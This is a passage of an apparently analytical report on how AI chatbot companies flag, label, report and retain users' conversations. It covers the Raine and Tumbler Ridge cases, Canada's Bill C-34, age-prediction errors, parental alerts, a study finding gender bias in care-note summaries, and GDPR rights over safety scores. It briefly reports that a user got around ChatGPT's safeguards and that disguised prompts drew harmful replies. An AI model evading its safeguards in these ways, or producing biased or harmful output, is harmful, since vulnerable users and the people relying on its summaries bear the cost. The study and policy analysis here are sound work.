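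Replying in court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that he had misused the service and got around its safeguards. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Like the complaint, this is one party's account. If the figure is correct, it supports OpenAI's defence, but it also suggests that ChatGPT detected signs of danger more than 100 times without OpenAI telling anyone who could have checked on him.

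Because real emergencies are rare, there is good reason not to call a parent after one flag. Their rarity is a much weaker reason to do nothing after 377 flags, since a user with that many is far more likely to be in danger than a user with one. How much more likely depends on whether the flagging errors are independent. For example, a novelist writing a book about suicide could collect hundreds of false flags, all because of the book. A person who read a few of her chats would probably notice this, so a high count seems a sensible trigger for human review even if it would be a bad trigger for an automatic alert.

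OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, the month after the lawsuit. Under the current rules, a case like Adam's could lead to an alert if the teenager's account was linked to a parent's and a reviewer saw the conversation in time.

In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* presented OpenAI's legal responsibility as undecided. It described families pursuing their claims in San Francisco, among them the father of a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October, though these suits make a wide range of claims.

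### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The date comes from BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the main facts about the earlier flag in a letter of 26 February from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

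Press reports add details that are not in the letter. According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, and management decided against it.

The Raines allege that nobody acted on the flags, whereas at Tumbler Ridge the detector worked, people reviewed the case and OpenAI enforced its rules. The dispute there was about the last step, in which people judged how dangerous the user was.

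The ban was also a weak safeguard. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the authorities named her, and then gave it to the police. A ban may make a dangerous user harder to watch, since OpenAI no longer sees what that person writes unless it recognises the new account.

### What OpenAI changed

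By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months" earlier, and such experts now help with difficult cases. The old criteria had apparently given too much weight to explicit plans. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would tell the police about the account it banned in June 2025.

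If OpenAI began revising its criteria months before the letter, it began before the shooting. It could then have applied the new criteria to recent bans for violence, and might have found this account in time to act. O'Leary does not say whether anybody did this, or exactly when the new criteria took effect.

OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. It did not commit to publishing how many people it reports.

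### What Canada's bill would require

Canada's federal government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate large chatbot services as well as social media. The bill does not directly require companies to report dangerous users to the police.

Section 51 would instead require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human. Section 52 would let the government add measures for these situations by regulation, and its wording is broad enough that a later regulation might conceivably require companies to notify the police.

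The bill would also require every operator to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to describe the criteria, "if any", that the operator uses to decide when to notify the police, and give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could harm a criminal investigation.

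The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general wanted the bill passed quickly even though it fell short of what the province had asked for. If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to disclose its threshold for calling the police, but it could still have decided not to call.

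None of this is in force, and the commission does not exist yet. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about a minimum age for social media and the definition of hate speech. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who said that, by the government's own estimates, setting up the regulator and having it issue rules could take 12 to 18 months or more.

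### The dispute over calling the police

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Earlier that month, lawyers had announced 30 new lawsuits by witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

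Nobody has established that a call would have prevented the shooting. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. CIGI uses this to argue that companies lack the context to judge a threat. The same facts also support reporting, because the police could have combined what they knew with a report that she was writing about gun violence. It is impossible to know whether they would have taken away the guns.

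In a separate case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has disputed that it has a legal duty to warn anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the attacker planned.

The main argument against mandatory reporting is that companies would report too many people. If a company can be penalized for failing to report someone who goes on to kill, but not for reporting a harmless user such as a novelist, it will tend to report both. CIGI expects that police would receive large numbers of ambiguous referrals and have to gather the missing context themselves. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that Canada could pass a law on notifying the police, but that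 reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil liberties group has posted on its website, warns that the bill will push companies to monitor and assess people's chats and disclose them to the police. The bill does not require disclosure, but the warning about monitoring seems right, because a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill somebody unless software checks what every user writes.

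A needless visit from armed police may frighten or humiliate someone who was only writing fiction, and it can become dangerous if the person is in a mental health crisis. People who hear about such visits may also stop telling chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts, including people a chatbot might have persuaded to get help.

These are strong arguments against reporting automated flags. They apply less well to Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the conversations and some reportedly wanted to call the police. OpenAI has not published how many other users prompted a similar debate and then did nothing violent, and the decision not to call the police can't be judged fairly without that number. If there were five such users in 2025, reporting them all would have been worthwhile for a chance of preventing the attack, but if there were 5,000, the police would have had that many people to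 investigate, with little to distinguish the future attacker from the rest.

The conversations would also help, because "scenarios involving gun violence" could describe anything from a crime story to a rehearsal for an attack. OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the attacker's chat history, according to the province's attorney general (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents. In October, OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

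## What happens to people who are mislabelled

Mislabelling a chat is more likely to make ChatGPT treat an adult as a child, or a parent worry over nothing, than to involve the police, who will never hear about most of the people affected. The harm also depends on the subject. Nobody thinks less of a user because a classifier flagged a CV or a character in a game, but a label about HIV, abortion or self-harm carries stigma, so other people may look down on the person or treat them worse even if the label is wrong.

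### How a question becomes a trait

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how soon after exposure an HIV test becomes reliable. The summary "The user asked about HIV testing" is accurate. A topic label might shorten this to "HIV", and readers would have to guess how the man is connected to HIV. A memory profile consists of statements about the user, so a model writing one might go further and write "User is worried about having HIV" or even "User has HIV", when the man may only have been studying for a nursing exam. ChatGPT made a harmless version of this mistake with the request for bands like Nirvana.

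If 1,000 people ask a chatbot about HIV testing and 10 of them have HIV, the label "HIV" is the correct topic for all 1,000 conversations, but anyone who takes it to mean that the user has HIV will be wrong about 990 people. Checking the labels against the transcripts would not reveal this error, because the labels are accurate. This mistake will mostly affect people who often ask about other people's problems, such as nurses, teachers and worried parents.

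### ChatGPT's guess at a user's age

OpenAI uses behaviour to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The January 2026 announcement, *Our approach to age prediction*, adds the user's stated age. OpenAI does not publish how much each signal counts. The system could plausibly misclassify a teacher who works on algebra worksheets every afternoon as under 18.

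ChatGPT's age prediction can override the date of birth a user gives. Predictions also change over time, so ChatGPT can reclassify somebody it has long treated as an adult.

Since August 2026, users whom ChatGPT classes as minors have received a version called ChatGPT for Teens. It restricts graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and takes more care with subjects such as extreme dieting. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot also avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. An adult misclassified as a minor keeps the account and sees no advertisements, but loses some features. This would be a nuisance for many people, but it would matter more to our novelist if ChatGPT became unwilling to help with the darker scenes in her book.

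ChatGPT emails users when a new prediction moves them into the teen version, and their account settings show the age category, so a mislabelled adult can at least find out what happened. OpenAI documents nothing comparable for safety summaries.

To correct the label, an adult has to go through Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. These are reasonable safeguards, but the user has to hand over more personal data to fix the model's mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who objected to the check as an invasion of privacy.

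OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeat this figure. The Decoder reports that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so around 12 million could be getting the adult version. OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, and the rate may have changed since.

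The 12% figure covers only minors whom the system missed. Neither article gives a rate for adults classed as minors, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how common the novelist's problem would be. If OpenAI set the system to class users as minors on weaker evidence, it would catch more teenagers but also misclassify more adults. An error rate of 1% would put a million of every 100 million adult users in the teen version.

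A minor classed as an adult can also ask for a correction, but may prefer the adult version. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says parents with a linked account may get a notice that the teen protections are about to end. If the notice is wrong, the parents cannot verify the child's age themselves and have to persuade the teenager to do it.

### What Meta shows parents

In April 2026, Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers raise with its chatbot, Meta AI. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see up to ten topics from the past seven days, but not the messages or replies. The teenager can see the topics too. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says a topic appears even if Meta AI did not answer the question.

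Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists 16 topics, including School, Entertainment, Relationships, and Health and Well-being, each with several sub-topics. When a teenager asks about one sub-topic, the report shows every sub-topic under the same topic. A girl's question about how to train for a five-kilometre race would presumably appear under Health and Well-being, whose sub-topics include emotional health and "substance use and recovery". Meta explains this in a note further down the page, but a parent who missed it could easily start worrying about drugs.

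Sexuality is not on Meta's list of topics. The closest sub-topic is probably "self-identity", which comes under "Relationships" along with friendships, families and couples. If a girl asks Meta AI whether she might be gay, her parents would probably see only "Relationships". In one of Meta's examples, a teenager's conversation about cheering up a friend with unkind siblings gets the same label.

This vagueness protects the girl, particularly if her parents would react badly. But the parents of the teenager with the sad friend also see the term "self-identity" and may draw the wrong conclusion. A more specific report would help those parents but expose the girl. It would also mislead the parents of anyone who asked about sexuality for a biology assignment.

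Even a vague topic can lead a child to reveal what she asked. Meta suggests that parents say, "I noticed you've been looking into [topic] lately." A girl who hears this about Relationships may believe her parents already know what she asked. Meta advises parents to look at the topics with their child and not to react with alarm. This should help in families that already get on well.

In July 2026, Meta announced that it would tell parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their child discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. It also gives parents expert advice on how to raise the subject, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta extended its alerts about repeated self-harm searches to Facebook in October.

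A teenager can discuss suicide because of a classmate, an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or their own despair. If the system alerts the parents without distinguishing between these, they will probably assume that their child is suicidal. Even a correct alert could do harm if the parents are causing the distress.

OpenAI tells parents less. Its parental controls do not give them access to conversations, and its alerts are for possible acute distress.

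### The case for telling parents

A false alarm will often lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation, but a missed warning may result in a death, because parents cannot help with a danger they do not know about. Adam Raine's father discovered his son's conversations about suicide only after Adam had died. Many other families could be in a similar position, since the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a policy report on companion chatbots, cites a survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and adds that many users of all ages turn to them for emotional support.

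This is a strong argument for alerts about self-harm if they work. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's alerts in 2026. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent. She said she had cut herself before and wanted to go further, but after 15 minutes the parent had received no alert. On another account, a tester wrote about making a plan to "end it" during a 30-minute chat, and this produced no alert either. Hour-long conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also produced none.

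A study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that ChatGPT's parental alerts varied across four countries and did not consistently identify risky chats, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). When the researchers disguised their risky prompts, the share of harmful responses rose to 82%.

Staged conversations cannot show how often ChatGPT misses real teenagers in danger. Common Sense Media's testers also used at least one new account, so the system may have had no earlier behaviour to go on. But their messages were explicit enough that a useful alert system should have caught them. Missed alerts do further harm if parents take silence as a sign that their child is safe and ask fewer questions than they might have without an alert system.

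The safety argument is weaker for weekly topic reports. The label "Health and Well-being" could appear for both a teenager with acne and one who is thinking about suicide, so parents can learn almost nothing about danger from it. The reports may still give families something to talk about, and Meta could keep that benefit while showing only the main topics, so that parents have no sub-topics to misread.

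### The same care notes with the gender changed

A model can also describe one group of people differently from another without saying anything false. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this on notes that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020 to describe the needs of older people receiving care from a London local authority. Councils have begun using language models to summarise such records, and care managers may rely on the summaries to decide how urgently somebody needs help.

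Rickman used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to make a copy of each note with the person's gender changed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", for example, while her age, reduced mobility and one-bedroom flat stayed the same. Rickman left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. Software then discarded any pair whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men.

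Four models summarised both versions under six different length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models were recent when Rickman chose them, and two were older, for comparison. Rickman scored how positive or negative the summaries sounded and counted words related to health, appearance and subjective judgements. He also compared how often individual words appeared, correcting for the large number of comparisons.

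| Model | Physical health terms (women / men) | Mental health terms (women / men) | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | No significant gender difference |
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | Largest differences |
| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | Some differences |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | A few differences |

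Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. It also described men's problems more directly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for a woman. In one pair, the man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

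Gemma's summaries of men sounded more negative, but this could help them, because councils allocate care according to need. A woman described as managing well "despite" her impairments may seem able to wait for care. Gemma's summaries made women's needs sound milder, unlike those of Anthropic's Clio, which tends to make conversations sound more alarming than they were.

The differences came mainly from what Gemma left out. Rickman found that the models invented diagnoses in only 18 of nearly 1.6 million opportunities. Someone checking one of Gemma's summaries for false statements could therefore approve it without noticing that it left out a woman's broken bone.

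BART wrote that one woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a sentence that did not appear in the man's version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that a single sentence like this could still affect what a care worker decides about the woman.

Llama 3's result matters as much as Gemma's, because it shows a small model can summarise these notes without a measurable gender difference. But this may not hold for other tasks. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. In a 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it, although researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find none.

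Rickman measured words rather than decisions about care, so the experiment does not show that any woman received less care. The notes were at most 500 words long and came from one part of London. Newer models may also behave differently. However, the pattern reappeared in about 400 artificial notes that Rickman generated so that others could repeat the analysis.

### From care records to chatbots

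The experiment is indirect evidence about conversation summaries and memory profiles. The models that write these also choose a few facts from a longer text, which may reveal the user's gender. If such a model behaved like Gemma, it might write "has a complex medical history" in a man's memory profile and "has some health concerns" in a woman's. The differences may not be the same size, however, because a chat consists largely of the user's own requests, whereas a care note is a professional's description of somebody else.

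Rickman's study is not evidence about chat titles, which are too short to include much about the person. Many titles are based on the opening exchange, which may not indicate the user's gender. But the method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could write several hundred opening messages such as "My husband says I'm overreacting to chest pain", swap the genders and check whether "chest pain" is left out of the title more often for women.

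The clearest direct evidence of harm is for age prediction, where adults have reported losing access to parts of a service because of a wrong label. None of these studies links a lost job, a family conflict or a refusal of care to a chat title or summary, but such harm would be hard to detect. For example, an employee whose manager saw "Bankruptcy and visa problems" in a list of chats might never learn that the title was the reason they were denied a promotion.

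### Users who hold back

Some people change what they tell a chatbot because they expect somebody to monitor the conversation. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth, and half lived in states that ban abortion.

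Most participants were willing to share intimate details in return for useful answers. Abortion was the main exception, and some were also wary of discussing sexually transmitted infections, sexual orientation or gender identity. They feared that a chatbot might flag what they wrote or infer something false about them, and that the authorities might obtain the conversation. Fear of prosecution over abortion was more common in states that ban it.

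Participants protected themselves by leaving out identifying details or sensitive health information. Some kept separate accounts for work and private life because of what their conversation history might reveal. This was a sensible precaution, since every chat has a title in the sidebar.

Withholding details from a chatbot can affect people's health. Ten of the 18 people had made decisions based on a chatbot's answers, such as changing their contraception or seeking a consultation about surgery. If a woman asks whether a medicine is safe but does not mention that she may be pregnant, the answer may be wrong for her.

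Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common this is. Kaleva and colleagues also spoke only to people who had used a chatbot for these questions, so they missed anyone who had been too afraid to use one. A stronger study would compare what people ask before and after they learn that a classifier checks their messages.

*56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a 2026 DuckDuckGo survey, found that only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in such findings. If the figure is roughly right, people may hold back more in what they tell chatbots as they hear about court cases and parental alerts.

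People who are mislabelled may also learn to disguise their questions. A pregnant woman who writes "my sister" when she means herself keeps the pregnancy out of her own profile, but the chatbot may then wrongly record that her sister is pregnant.

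## How long labels are kept and what rights users have over them

If a classifier has flagged a chat, the company may keep the text for years and the classifier's score for longer, even if the user deletes the chat. Anthropic's rules are the easiest to follow because it publishes a retention period for both.

### Anthropic's retention periods

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers the consumer plans. Anthropic sets no fixed period for an ordinary chat that the user leaves in the account. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same two periods to its business products.

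Both figures go back to at least 2024, but the rule for scores has become narrower. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, the company kept scores from all products for seven years, whether or not it had flagged the chat. The current version gives the seven-year period only for flagged chats. A classifier usually has to score a chat to establish that it is harmless, so Anthropic presumably produces many scores for which it no longer publishes a retention period.

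Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions no new retention periods in its summary of changes. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded a further edit on 12 September that added 11 sentences and changed 2, so the July wording may not be the latest.

Users can also lengthen these periods. If they let Anthropic train its models on their chats, the company may keep the data for up to five years in a form that does not identify them. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained. Clicking thumbs up or down lets Anthropic store the whole conversation for five years (down from ten in 2024), which can be longer than it keeps a chat flagged for safety.

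Anthropic may keep any chat beyond these limits to comply with the law, resolve a dispute or combat violations of its policy.

### What remains after a user deletes a flagged chat

Suppose the novelist asks Claude about sleeping pills on 1 March 2026. A classifier wrongly flags the chat as a violation that day, and she deletes it on 10 March. She has not allowed training on her chats or rated any replies. Anthropic does not say when the two-year and seven-year periods begin, so the dates below assume they begin with the flag.

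| Date | What happens | What Anthropic may still have |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | The chat disappears from her history | The text and the scores |
| 9 April 2026 | The 30-day limit for an ordinary deleted chat passes | The text and the scores |
| 1 March 2028 | The two-year limit for flagged text passes | The scores |
| 1 March 2033 | The seven-year limit for scores passes | Neither, unless an exception applies |

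For the last five years of the retention period, Anthropic could have a score marking her chat as a violation without the text that would show it was about a novel. The retention periods depend on the automated flag, and Anthropic does not say it deletes anything sooner if a reviewer finds the flag was wrong.

Anthropic may also use the flagged text to train its safety models, even if the user has opted out of training. According to ConductAtlas' comparison of the January and July policies, Anthropic first separates the text from the user's ID but can link the two again to enforce its rules. Anthropic gives no separate retention period for these copies or for summaries from Clio's account-linked safety runs.

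### How OpenAI and Google compare

The table compares the consumer services, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). "Not stated" means that these documents, or Anthropic's, give no retention period.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Not stated | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
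| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Not stated |
| Temporary or incognito chat | 30 days | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Not stated; OpenAI may keep content it has banned | Not stated; Google may keep some data longer to prevent abuse |
| Safety scores | Up to 7 years if flagged, otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chats that people have reviewed | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
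| Chats attached to feedback | 5 years | Not stated | Up to 3 years if reviewed |

Google's 72-hour period for temporary chats is the shortest in the table, but Google may keep some of these chats longer. It says that people may review even temporary chats for safety, and that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before outside reviewers see it. This hides the account holder's name from them, unless the chat contains identifying details like those in the novelist's CV. Once her chat was disconnected, the novelist could no longer find the reviewed copy and delete it.

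A ChatGPT user could not work out a timeline like the one for Claude, because OpenAI does not publish how long it keeps safety scores or banned content. Anthropic's seven-year retention period is long, but users can at least know about it and object.

### A court order that overrode deletion

In 2025, a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. Magistrate judge Ona T. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted from then on. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the court wanted to find out whether the chats that users deleted contained a disproportionate share of the evidence.

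OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers using its models. It did not apply to Enterprise and Edu customers, or to developers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to retain their data. Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) points out that the order also covered private chats.

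Wang refused OpenAI's request to reconsider the preservation order. OpenAI then filed an objection with the district judge on 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), arguing that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people. The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the order, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September.

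OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also has to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts that the parties agreed on. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was holding data from April to September 2025. That period starts before the order, probably because OpenAI had not yet erased chats that users deleted in the 30 days before it. If the novelist lived in Ohio and deleted her chat in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept it long after the usual 30 days, whereas the ordinary rules would have applied again to a user in Dublin.

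OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data, and that it would not give the data to the publishers "at this time". In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles, so they may not be the deleted chats. OpenAI has not said whether the data it preserved includes titles or safety scores.

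### Whether a label is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. The case arose under an earlier law with almost the same definition.

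A summary or safety score is almost certainly personal data if the company can link it to an account, even though a model produced it. Like an examiner's comment, it assesses something a person wrote.

A company could reply, citing *YS and Others* (2014), that a safety score is only an analysis of a text under the company's rules and so is not personal data. In that case, the same court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. The argument looks weak after *Nowak*, in which the court said that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A score that can lead to a closed account clearly affects the user.

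Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to some inferences, including those about health and sexual orientation. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 9 to information that reveals someone's orientation only indirectly, such as a partner's name. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A false memory entry such as "User has HIV" would therefore count as health data.

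Percentages and cluster descriptions usually fall outside the GDPR because nobody can trace them to a person. Under recital 26, flagged text that Anthropic has separated from a user's ID is still personal data if the company can link it back to the user with additional information.

### Getting a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it will keep it, or at least how it decides how long. In its July policy, Anthropic commits to answering GDPR requests within a month, with up to two more months for complex cases. A company can withhold details that would expose other people or its trade secrets, which might include the exact threshold for a flag, but it cannot refuse all information on these grounds.

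The standard exports seem to contain less than this. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists "conversation data and the user data for your account". OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* lists the chat history and "other relevant account data". Neither page mentions conversation summaries, safety scores or flags. The only titles OpenAI specifically mentions are those of shared chats, in *Data Export*. Exports can include memories, which were in the data that users gave Dash and colleagues.

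One possible reason for the gap is that Article 20, the right to move data to another service, covers only data that a person has "provided". European regulators' guidance excludes inferences a company has made. An export without safety scores could therefore comply with Article 20 but would not fully answer a request under Article 15.

A user who wants the scores should ask for them by name. OpenAI accepts requests through its Privacy Portal as well as the export button in ChatGPT's settings, but does not say whether the portal returns more data than the button. Users should ask for a copy before they delete anything, because OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats. If the novelist deleted her flagged chat first, her export might omit it even though OpenAI still had the text.

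### Correcting, deleting or objecting to a label

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and misleadingly incomplete data completed. If a summary reads "User asked about a fatal dose of sleeping pills", for example, the novelist could ask OpenAI to add that the question was for a book. Article 18 lets users demand that a company restrict its use of a disputed record while checking it.

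A score is harder to correct. A company could reply that the classifier did return 0.9, so the record is accurate. In *Nowak*, the court said that accuracy depends on why an organisation collected the data, and that an exam candidate cannot use the right of correction to fix wrong answers. The novelist's best argument would be that the company keeps the score as evidence of a violation, and that the score is wrong for that purpose.

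Under Article 17, people can have data erased if the company no longer needs it or has no lawful reason to keep it. Exceptions include data needed for legal obligations or legal claims. Article 21 lets people object to processing that a company justifies by its "legitimate interests", one of the legal bases Anthropic gives for preventing abuse. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. It could probably show them for someone who had threatened a shooting, but would struggle with a novelist whom a reviewer had already cleared.

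Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Anthropic says it makes no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot account may be too minor to count, but a police referral could count if the human reviewer merely approved what the classifier flagged.

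These rulings concern exams, credit and advertising, so their application to chatbot labels is an inference, though for access a fairly safe one.

### Reasons for keeping labels for years

Companies need to keep some records to catch repeat abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires business customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of retention, and gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Thirty days may be enough to catch that kind of attack, but not every danger. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after OpenAI banned the shooter's first account. Records from that account could in principle have helped OpenAI recognise her second one, and keeping them for two years would have covered the gap.

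Appeals are another reason for keeping data, since Anthropic says it may keep chats to resolve disputes. But a fair appeal requires the conversation itself. If a score is kept for five years after the text is deleted, it may harm a user who can no longer prove that it was wrong.

Old chats can also improve classifiers. When Anthropic extended retention for users who allow training, it said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that their data would make its systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train safety models on flagged chats. The novelist's chat would be a useful example if a person had marked the flag as a mistake, but the classifier would learn from the text and the corrected label, and neither needs to stay linked to her account.

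The best argument for keeping scores longer than transcripts is that scores reveal much less. A company could see from a few numbers that a classifier had flagged an account every month for three years, without storing what the user wrote. Anthropic's retention page does not explain why the company needs to keep scores for seven years. The novelist's mistaken score from 2026 could still be on file in 2033, though Anthropic will probably have replaced the classifier several times by then.

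Any stored record can also leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it fought the preservation order, although its own policy sets no time limit for keeping banned content. The order was far broader than that policy, since it covered people who had broken no rules.

Some safety checks may not require long storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for risks across several interactions without breaking the company's promise to some business customers not to keep their prompts or the replies. If it works, companies will have less reason to store transcripts for detecting patterns, but someone appealing against a flag would still need a copy of the chat.
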